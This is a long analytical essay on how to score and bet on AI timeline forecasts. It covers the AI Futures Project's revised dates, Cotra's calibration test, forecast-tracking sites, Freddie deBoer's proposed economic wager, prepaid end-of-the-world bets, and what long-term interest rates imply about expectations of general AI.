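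In August 2026, the project moved its forecast slightly earlier and added two ways of estimating the date, one from company revenue and one from coding uplift, the speedup AI gives programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI makes programmers 2 times as fast and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. He also estimated that the gain, which is the speedup minus 1, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028.

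The new methods and the old one gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people chose the numbers for every method. They tried to avoid seeing the results before choosing the numbers, but they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

They also changed what they were forecasting. Until August they had not settled whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. The new dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. If a government imposes a slowdown, nobody will be able to score the new dates. They also don't contradict a sceptic who expects a ban and therefore says "never".

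Brendan Halstead, the third author, made the forecast that will be easiest to score. The model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. To score his forecast, a judge would still need some way to tell what a company "would rather" do.

### An old date reported as news

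Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 when "AI 2027" came out, though the project considered 2027 the most likely year. In January 2026 his median was December 2030. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 12 October 2026) incorrectly reported that he had moved it from 2027 to 2034 that January. By October the project had also moved its dates earlier twice.

The year 2034 came from the project's website, which by default showed the new model's results with Lifland's settings. Writing for a Japanese technology site in January, Isshiki (2026) reported those results as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, neither of which was a date for AGI. Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* also links 2034 to superintelligence. The body of Voss's article does the same, but its headline and summary link 2034 to AGI.

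The reasons given for the delay also changed in the retelling. Isshiki blamed shortages of electricity, data centres and chips, and Voss wrote of similar limits, but the project had attributed much of the delay to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research.

Lifland and colleagues had corrected these errors on 27 January, naming stories in The Guardian, The Independent and other outlets. They accepted part of the blame because they had not displayed their medians prominently, and they changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings. A forecast is harder to misquote when it always appears with a full label, as in "Kokotajlo's median for AGI, as of January 2026: December 2030". A journalist writing in October would at least know from the date to look for a newer version.

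### Fast progress that counted as slow

A forecaster can see AI improve faster than ever and still correctly conclude that general AI is further away than he thought. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, reached this conclusion in August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he lowered his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research from 25% to 15% by the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% by the start of 2033.

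By METR's measure, the length of tasks that AI could complete doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt saw good arguments for much faster progress. He thought much larger training runs might allow AI to complete eight-hour tasks with a 50% success rate by August. Those training runs took place, but they didn't produce such a jump.

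Greenblatt's cut from 25% to 15% for full automation by 2029 implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.53. He was treating the year's results as about half as probable in a world where full automation arrives by 2029 as in one where it doesn't. He moved half of the 10 points to 2029 to 2032, which rose from 25% to 30%, and the other half to "2033 or later, or never", which rose from 50% to 55%.

A reader asked Greenblatt whether he was reacting too strongly to one model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. He replied that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that the release had only prompted him to write up the year.

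He also predicted that the doubling time would be about 170 days over the next two years. The following April, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a considerably faster doubling time of four to four and a half months. In the comments on Kokotajlo and colleagues' April update, someone who appears to be Greenblatt gave dates close to Lifland's. Another reader pointed out that these seemed earlier than the dates he had held at the beginning of 2025. If so, he had reversed the whole revision in well under a year, and anyone can trace both changes because he had written down the numbers.

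### Pairs of easy and hard tasks

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, designed her 2026 predictions to test her calibration, or whether the things she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. She published them in January on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), and the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, reposted them. In each of five categories, she named one task she gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. On 13 August she reviewed all ten predictions with a lot of help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

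| Category | 80% task | August | 20% task | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not met |
| Logistics | Organize a birthday party for about 20 children | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Not yet | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
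| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make an excellent long text adventure or visual novel | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | "Beaten in spirit" |

If Cotra is well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the 80% tasks and one of the 20% tasks. With both lists, she can distinguish errors that would look the same on one. If AI progresses more slowly than she expected, it will manage too few tasks on both lists, and if it progresses faster, it will manage too many. If she is simply overconfident, it will manage too few of the 80% tasks and too many of the 20% tasks.

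A test of only ten tasks can still provide some evidence about her forecasts. If her probabilities are right and the tasks are independent, AI has a 54% chance of managing at least four easy tasks and at most one hard one. If every task is a coin toss, the chance is 3.5%, so that result would be about 15 times as probable under her forecasts.

Her August verdicts are provisional. A task can go from unmet to met but not back, so an early count makes the 80% forecasts look worse than they will in December and the 20% forecasts look better. Suppose nothing changes by then, and the visual novel counts as met but the birthday party doesn't. Her average Brier score is then 0.22 if the mathematics paper counts and 0.16 if it doesn't. Forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25, so her advantage over that baseline is either 0.03 or 0.09, depending on how the paper is judged.

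Cotra's forecast could be judged either way. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified them. Cotra at first considered her forecast clearly beaten. Then several people told her that AI couldn't explain such results well enough to write the paper by itself. She still ruled against herself "in spirit" because she had mainly been thinking about the mathematics. But her forecast specifies a paper, so a judge who kept to the wording would not rule against her until AI had written one by itself.

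The AI model Fable thought that an AI had probably organized a birthday party somewhere without anyone documenting it. Sol, another AI model, disagreed, and Cotra leaned towards Sol. Fable also believed at first that AI had met the video task, but when Cotra asked the models for the best examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Asking for an example is a sensible check on any judge, especially an AI model grading what AI can do. Fable's own game of *Pokémon FireRed*, which it finished in about 50 hours, was part of the evidence for the first task.

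Cotra's impression was that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but she gave no formula. In January she had also put a 5% chance on AI surpassing the leading human expert in every domain by the end of 2026. In the August post on Planned Obsolescence, she declined to raise such figures automatically. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. The same bias probably affects most records of AI forecasts, because tasks that a judge can score cleanly tend to be ones that developers can train a system to do.

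### Who picks the claims

People who grade themselves choose both the predictions and the grades. An outsider can take over the grading, but then has to decide which predictions to include. AI Forecast Ledger selects what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. On 15 August 2026 it listed 12, of which five were settled:

- **Hit:** an AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (Eliezer Yudkowsky).
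- **Missed:** AI outperforms radiologists within five years of 2016 (Geoffrey Hinton).
- **Missed:** AI writes 90% of code by 2025 (Dario Amodei).
- **Missed:** AI is smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk).
- **Missed:** AI agents join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman).

The site summarizes this as a 20% success rate. But Yudkowsky had given the gold medal only a 16% chance, so the single "hit" was an event he thought unlikely. His Brier score for it was 0.71, much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have earned.

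The misses are equally hard to interpret. If all five forecasters had meant "there is a 20% chance", one success in five would be perfect calibration, with an average Brier score of 0.16. If they had all meant 90%, the score would be 0.65. Five results are also so few that they are compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

A sceptic who answered "no" to all five claims would have been right four times without knowing anything about AI. That score would be less impressive than it sounds, because the most publicised predictions about AI usually promise something dramatic within a few years, and those with the nearest deadlines settle first. None of the five settled claims is a sceptic's failed forecast, such as Caplan's expectation that AI would still struggle with his exams. The 20% rate at which these claims came true is therefore no guide to AI forecasts in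 general.

Comparing forecasters fairly requires them to answer the same questions. In a survey of predictions for 2025, Cotra expected three AI companies to reach $17 billion in combined annualized revenue, but the actual figure was $30.5 billion. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents as a whole predicted only about half the actual revenue, so she did about as well as the group, though her error would look serious on its own. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also used shared questions to compare people with different views. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later.

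Another outside record, *2025 in AI predictions*, covers a wider range of claims and includes probabilities where people gave them. One entry gives a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.36. The record also includes a prediction by Marcus, a sceptic, that no system would solve more than four of the ten Marcus-Brundage tasks by the end of that year. It marks Musk's claim "mostly false" and notes that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to evaluate, whereas AI Forecast Ledger marks it as missed.

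### Who judges them

AI Forecast Ledger shows the grading rule for each claim, links to archived evidence and has two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check the verdicts blind. These are good safeguards against careless or biased readings of the evidence, but they don't help if the rule measures the wrong thing. Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, so people should stop training them. The site grades this by headcount, citing a 17.3% rise in US radiologists between 2014 and 2023. That shows his advice was bad, but not whether AI could read scans better than radiologists by 2021, which was his forecast.

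*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", which predicted general AI by 2027. It marks three "on track", one "wrong", two "open" and two "pending". Taking every prediction from one essay prevents a grader from collecting only the wildest claims in the field. A single author did the work, with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude, and acknowledged that concrete predictions are more likely to get a grade than strategic ones.

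The prediction marked "wrong" was that open-source AI would fade while American companies kept their methods secret. By mid-2026, models that anyone could download were about three to six months behind the best private ones. A commenter replied that the private companies still had a meaningful lead. The grader conceded that the margin for "wrong" was not huge, but had already published that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reverse the verdict. The grader had thus committed to a test in advance, as a forecaster does by writing down likelihoods before a release.

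The tally favors Aschenbrenner more than it appears to. AI revenue was well behind his projection on every estimate the grader cites, but the grader discusses this below the table and gives the projection no mark. Marking a forecast "on track" is also a prediction that it will come true, and that mark can stay in place for years. The State of AI Report, an investor's annual review, grades its own predictions more strictly. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training one model. It marked this as a miss after twelve months, although the prediction later came true, and it publishes separate explanations of its worst misses.

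The two-year scorecard also compares Aschenbrenner with other forecasters, but only by their dates for general AI, which are based on different definitions. It gives 2040 as the median date from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The AI Impacts survey of that size gave 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for every occupation. A second person grading the forecasts might have caught the discrepancy.

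### When the wording changes

All these grades assume that the forecast has not changed since its author made it. AI Forecast Ledger keeps a dated history for each claim. Its entry for Hinton shows that the site added the claim on 24 June 2026, withdrew the grade a day later for a stricter review and restored it on 2 July with the evidence.

The AI Futures Project is less consistent. Its December 2025 announcement has a clarification marked "Added Jan 2026". But a podcast reading of the announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2025), puts full coding automation "about 3 years" later than the old model did, while the blog now gives about three to five years. The August update also exists in two versions. The scenario had Chinese AI about six months behind the best American models. The blog calls this basically right because the measured gap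 is about seven months, while a copy of Lifland and colleagues' post on the mirror site GreaterWrong gives the same verdict but puts the gap at about four months. Neither version has a note beside the figure.

Cotra's wording also changed. In January the hard gaming task was to match "a top player" at *Slay the Spire 2*. Her August post quotes it as matching a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is a lower standard. AI met neither standard, so the verdict is the same. If AI had reached a level between the two, the verdict would have depended on which wording her 20% forecast referred to, and readers would have had to work that out. Brooks avoids this problem by reprinting his 2018 wording every year.

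## Wagers that find no taker, and what money can measure

Brooks and Cotra can grade their own forecasts without anyone's consent, but a bet needs an opponent. Sceptics often treat the lack of one as proof that AI optimists don't believe what they say.

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, proposed a three-year bet that the US economy would stay "normal". He dislikes forecasts about AI, and in the same post he told people who write about it to "prove, don't predict" and said he would take extreme claims seriously only if someone could show him results now. He offered the bet because he thought nothing else would get people to take scepticism seriously. But his own rule of thumb, that tomorrow will be mostly like today, is also a forecast, and he put numbers on it in the bet.

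The stake was $5,000. To win, deBoer needs all 17 statements to be true on 14 February 2029. The table lists them in shortened form, with the chance traders gave each one on Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*.

| Measure | What deBoer needs | Traders' chance |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 18% or lower | 89% |
| Labour force participation, ages 25–54 | 68% or higher | 87% |
| Jobs in any single official occupational category | No loss of 50% or more | 71% |
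| GDP after inflation, against February 2026 | −30% to +35% | 86% |
| Growth in labour productivity | At most 8% in any year and 20% over three years | 78% |
| S&P 500 share index, against February 2026 | −60% to +225% | 87% |
| Consumer price inflation, three-year average | −2% to +18% a year | 89% |
| Median profit margin of the Fortune 500 | 2% to 35% | 88% |
| Five largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | At most 65% | 91% |
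| Jobs in professional and business services | Down by at most 35% | 87% |
| Jobs for software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers combined | Down by at most 45% | 85% |
| Median real wage in computer and mathematical jobs | Down by at most 60% | 92% |
| Graduates' earnings premium over people with only high school | At least 30% | 87% |
| Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1 | Below 0.60 | 92% |
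| Income share of the top 1% | Below 35% | 85% |
| Wealth share of the top 0.1% | Below 30% | 87% |
| Median household income relative to the mean | Down by at most 40% | 89% |

If the 17 conditions were independent, these prices would imply an 8% chance of deBoer winning. Traders in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander* put his chance at 60%, not far below the 71% for the condition least likely to hold. They evidently thought that if the conditions failed, several would fail together in one upheaval.

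Most of the thresholds are very generous to deBoer. GDP could grow by 10% a year, or unemployment could reach 17%, and he would still win. One commenter on Manifold objected that an economy just inside these limits would be unprecedented and would fit Alexander's view better than deBoer's. When the economist Arnold Kling discussed the bet in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer replied there that unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. He had found it hard to choose limits that an ordinary catastrophe wouldn't break.

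The condition on occupational categories has the opposite fault. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes US employment figures, uses both broad groups and narrow occupations, and deBoer didn't say which he meant. Kling warned that some small sub-category might fall from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. A Manifold commenter suggested interpreters and translators, whose work AI already does fairly well. On LessWrong, zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except this one. If narrow occupations count, deBoer could lose $5,000 because of translators even if he is right about the rest of the economy.

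### Alexander's reply

Alexander answered that his median date for general AI was in the early 2030s and that such profound economic effects might take a few more years. He made a counteroffer of the same bet for 2036, which *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (precariatmusings, 2026) describes as a conditional acceptance. They had not agreed on a bet when deBoer gave an interview on 18 February, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), and they don't appear to have agreed since.

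In the interview, deBoer accused AI's promoters of making an extravagant claim and retreating to a narrower one when challenged. That doesn't fit Alexander's forecast. In *My AI Opinions*, published in June, Alexander (2026) gave a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034 of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A straight line between those figures gives about 29% by February 2029. To want an even bet, he would need more than a 50% chance that some condition fails, so he had good reason to decline. Adding a few years to his median gives a date around 2036, when the bet would be roughly fair by his own estimate.

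The terms would have been a better test of a prediction that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made that same week. In a passage precariatmusings quotes, he said AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months.

### Economic effects and capabilities

In a passage quoted by Kling, deBoer said he chose economic measures because they are more or less objective, whereas people can keep changing what they mean by "AGI". If the two sides use government statistics, they don't have to argue about whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer. Economic measures also test whether companies use AI enough to change jobs, wages or output, which a bet on capability does not.

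An economic bet can miss a capable system that nobody has had time to adopt, or that regulation keeps out of most workplaces. The sceptic can also lose the bet because of a recession. Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 30% chance of existing by February 2029. If it exists, at least one of deBoer's conditions has a 50% chance of failing, and if it doesn't, a 15% chance. A failure would then raise the forecaster's probability that general AI exists to 59%, and a clean win for deBoer would lower it to 20%. Either result would be informative, but neither would come close to settling whether general AI exists.

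The bet may reveal little about the longer dispute. Setting aside the condition on occupational categories, Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, but he expected many or all of the limits to be broken within six or eight years. He and deBoer could therefore take the same side of the three-year bet and disagree about almost everything after it. In the interview, deBoer based his view on history, saying that US productivity growth was nearly the same as before the internet and smartphones, despite all they had changed. Caplan relied on a similar base rate when he bet against AI on his exams. Such a base rate may be more reliable for deBoer's bet, because an AI can pass an exam on the day of its release, while companies take years to reorganize around a new technology.

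Other people have found takers for economic bets. In May 2025, Vasco Grilo and the superforecaster David Manheim made a bet on average US unemployment in 2027. If it is above 8%, Grilo donates $2,000 to a recipient of Manheim's choice; otherwise, Manheim donates $1,000 to a recipient of Grilo's choice (Grilo, 2025, *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*). Manheim's break-even probability is 33%. The single threshold makes the bet easy to judge, but Manheim would also win if a recession unrelated to AI pushed unemployment above 8%.

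Caplan has a $5,000 bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that runs to the end of 2044. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. Like deBoer's range for GDP, the bet allows for both a boom and a collapse. It gives companies almost two decades to adopt AI, but Caplan himself judges the outcome.

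In spring 2025, another sceptic forecast capability and economic effects together in a post on the EA Forum, predicting that on 1 January 2030 general AI would not exist and would still not be imminent. The post gave no probability, and "imminent" would be hard to judge. Its reasons included the lack of a clear effect on productivity and leading models' very low scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test the author called a low bar. A commenter replied that models might jump to high scores within a generation or two, and GPT-5.6 Sol later passed 90%. The author had said that a high score would show incremental progress towards general AI, so the result should weaken the forecast somewhat, though the forecast remains open.

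One commenter on the post offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines or their supposed implications. The commenter suggested betting on unemployment, economic growth, energy consumption or global catastrophes, and left the other side to propose terms. Someone could decline simply because drafting the criteria would take more time than the bet was worth.

### Why people refuse

Even a complete offer may involve too little money to matter. Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy can buy shares in companies that would profit, and might make far more than $5,000. Musk's silence when Marcus offered him bets of up to $1 million is hard to interpret because that sum would make no difference to him. He may have doubted his forecast or not wanted to give a critic publicity.

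People can also refuse a bet because they doubt the other person will pay. In another EA Forum discussion, a sceptic was willing in principle to bet against general AI arriving by 2036, but asked whether such a bet was legal and how to make the loser pay. The sceptic had no money to spare for an internet bet with someone who might disappear with it. A trusted third party can hold the stakes, but then neither side can use the money for years.

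The writer Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, calculated what that costs on Long Bets, the site that hosts the Kapor–Kurzweil wager. Both sides must stake the same amount, and the winner's charity receives the proceeds. Gwern assumed that the site's cautious fund would earn 3% a year for the charity, against 7% in the stock market. If *p* is the bettor's chance of winning and *t* the number of years, a bet beats investing the money and donating it later only when

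2*p* × 1.03ᵗ > 1.07ᵗ.

The first column of results uses Gwern's 3%. The second assumes that the fund earns nothing for the charity, Gwern's worst case.

| Length of bet | Chance of winning needed, 3% return | Chance needed, no return |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 54% | 57% |
| 5 years | 60% | 70% |
| 10 years | 73% | 98% |
| 15 years | 89% | Impossible |
| 18 years | 99% | Impossible |

If a bet at even odds lasts longer than just over 18 years, even a bettor who is certain to win would do better to invest the money. The Kapor–Kurzweil bet lasts 27 years, so a bettor would need a 140% chance of winning to do as well as by investing. Both men must have had other reasons to bet, such as publicity or principle. A sceptic who turns down an even bet on 2050 under these rules therefore hasn't shown what they believe about general AI.

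The problem is smaller if the stakes earn a higher return. In Warren Buffett's bet that an index fund would outperform hedge funds, the two sides put the stakes into a US Treasury bond and later into shares of Buffett's company, according to Gwern.

Gwern also wanted to bet against about 41 open predictions on the site, but few or none of the forecasters accepted. By Gwern's count, over three times as many expired predictions had proved false as true. Refusal is perhaps better evidence of weak conviction here, because these people had paid a fee to publish their forecasts on a betting site, though some had probably just stopped thinking about the subject.

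General AI adds a difficulty of its own, which is that it may change what money is worth to the winner. An optimist who expects it to make everyone rich will have less use for $5,000 if he wins, and one who expects it to kill everyone will have no use for the money at all. Let *v* be the value of a dollar after general AI arrives, compared with a dollar if it doesn't. At even odds, an optimist who thinks general AI has probability *p* should accept only if

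*pv* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1 / (1 + *v*).

If a dollar is worth a quarter as much after general AI, an optimist should accept an even bet only if he is more than 80% sure that general AI will arrive by the deadline. Someone who is 70% sure will refuse, although he thinks it is more likely than not. The sceptic has an advantage, because he would pay any losses in dollars he expects to value less. If he also expects a dollar to be worth a quarter as much, he should accept the bet if he sees more than a 20% chance that the deadline will pass without general AI. On these assumptions, a sceptic's eagerness to bet and an optimist's reluctance are equally weak evidence of what they believe.

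### Paying the pessimist first

The usual way to bet on catastrophe is to pay the pessimist in advance. In January 2017 Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid him $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for consumer prices, if AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan gives these terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* and in the original announcement (Caplan 2017), which set a deadline of 1 February 2017 for the first payment. The criterion is whether biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth.

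The $100 and $200 don't imply a 50% chance of catastrophe, because Yudkowsky has the use of the money for 13 years. Let *p* be the probability that AI ends the world by the deadline. At a 3% real return, meaning a return above inflation, $100 grows to

$100 × 1.03¹³ = $146.85.

The break-even probability makes that equal to the expected repayment:

146.85 = 200(1 − *p*), so *p* = 26.6%.

At that rate, Yudkowsky should accept if he puts the chance of catastrophe above about 27%, and Caplan should accept if he puts it below. This break-even probability depends heavily on the assumed real return, falling from 50% at a zero return to 6% at 5%. If the world survives, the repayment gives Caplan about 5.5% a year above inflation, so if he could reliably earn more elsewhere, he would lose money by betting even if he was certain of surviving. Likewise, someone who would otherwise borrow at a higher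 rate could take Yudkowsky's side as a cheap loan without holding any view about AI.

Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* reports that Greg Colburn later accepted the same kind of bet. Caplan paid him $250, and Colburn will repay $500 adjusted for inflation if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Doubling the money over a shorter period is a better deal for Caplan. With six years to go, for instance, he would break even at a 3% return if the probability of the world ending were 40%.

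Prepayment gives the pessimist money while it is still useful, but it moves the risk of non-payment to the optimist. If Caplan thought there was a 10% chance that Yudkowsky wouldn't repay him, his break-even probability would fall from 27% to 18%. The pessimist gets little from the bet if he saves the money so that he can repay it, but spending it gives the optimist more reason to worry about repayment.

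The bet can't improve Yudkowsky's public record either, because nobody would be left to record his win if the world ended before 2030. If the world survives, Caplan adds another win to his list. Pessimists will therefore lose every bet on human extinction that gets recorded as settled.

### Prepaying a bet on "never"

Caplan's form of bet doesn't work for "never" without a change, because the optimist repays only once general AI has failed to arrive, and no date can establish that it never will. Yearly repayments would solve this. The sceptic would pay the optimist a lump sum now, and the optimist would pay back a fixed amount, adjusted for inflation, at the end of each year until general AI arrives.

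Forecasters A and B from the scoring examples give "never" 80% and 10%, and spread the rest evenly over the next 20 years. Suppose B offers to pay A $100 a year, adjusted for inflation, until general AI arrives. At a 3% real return, the payments would be worth $3,333 today if they never stopped. The chance that general AI will end them lowers this to about $2,820 by A's forecast and $1,035 by B's. If A buys the promise for $2,000, both expect to gain. A earns 5% a year above inflation until general AI arrives, and B can spend the $2,000 before then.

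This suits a claim of "never" quite well, because A receives some credit each year and no one has to choose a final date. But A needs 20 payments to recover the original $2,000, and B has to keep paying for decades after the money is gone. Both could die before the agreement ends, and their heirs would then need a judge who could say when general AI had arrived.

The arrangement is a loan with no final repayment date, and the sceptic charges extra interest for the risk that general AI will end the payments. If enough lenders expected general AI, ordinary interest rates should change for similar reasons.

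### What interest rates reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term real interest rates show whether financial markets expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now. People who expect to be dead have less reason too. In both cases lenders should demand more interest, so low long-term rates suggest that investors expect neither outcome soon. In its simplest form, the textbook relation behind the argument is

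*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer.

With 1% impatience, 2% growth, no extinction risk and γ equal to 1, the rate is 3%. If savers expected 10% growth, it would rise to 11%. If they expected 2% growth but a 2% yearly risk of extinction, it would rise to 5%, the rate A earns in the example. Investors don't have to agree on a definition of general AI, and far more money is at stake than in any bet between writers. Chow and colleagues consider this the best outside evidence on timelines, though they present it as one model to use alongside others.

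The argument depends on well-informed investors correcting a rate that is too low, which they may be unable to do. Someone who expects general AI in 15 years can bet on higher rates by selling long-term bonds short, but will lose money until other investors agree. If they don't agree until general AI arrives, the profit may come too late to be useful. Borrowing to enlarge the bet makes it harder to keep the position open that long. Investors also get almost no feedback on 30-year forecasts, so they have little chance to learn who makes good ones. Long-term rates may therefore reflect most investors' casual assumptions about growth far more than the views of people who have studied AI.

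Because of this objection, low interest rates seem to be only weak evidence against a forecast of general AI in the 2040s. They are better evidence against an arrival within a few years, since a trader who expects one has less time to wait. High rates would also be ambiguous, because heavy government borrowing can raise them.

Even a perfectly efficient bond market would be of limited help in testing a forecast that general AI will never arrive. A 30-year bond issued in 2026 matures in 2056, so its interest rate would be much the same whether investors expected general AI in 2070 or never.
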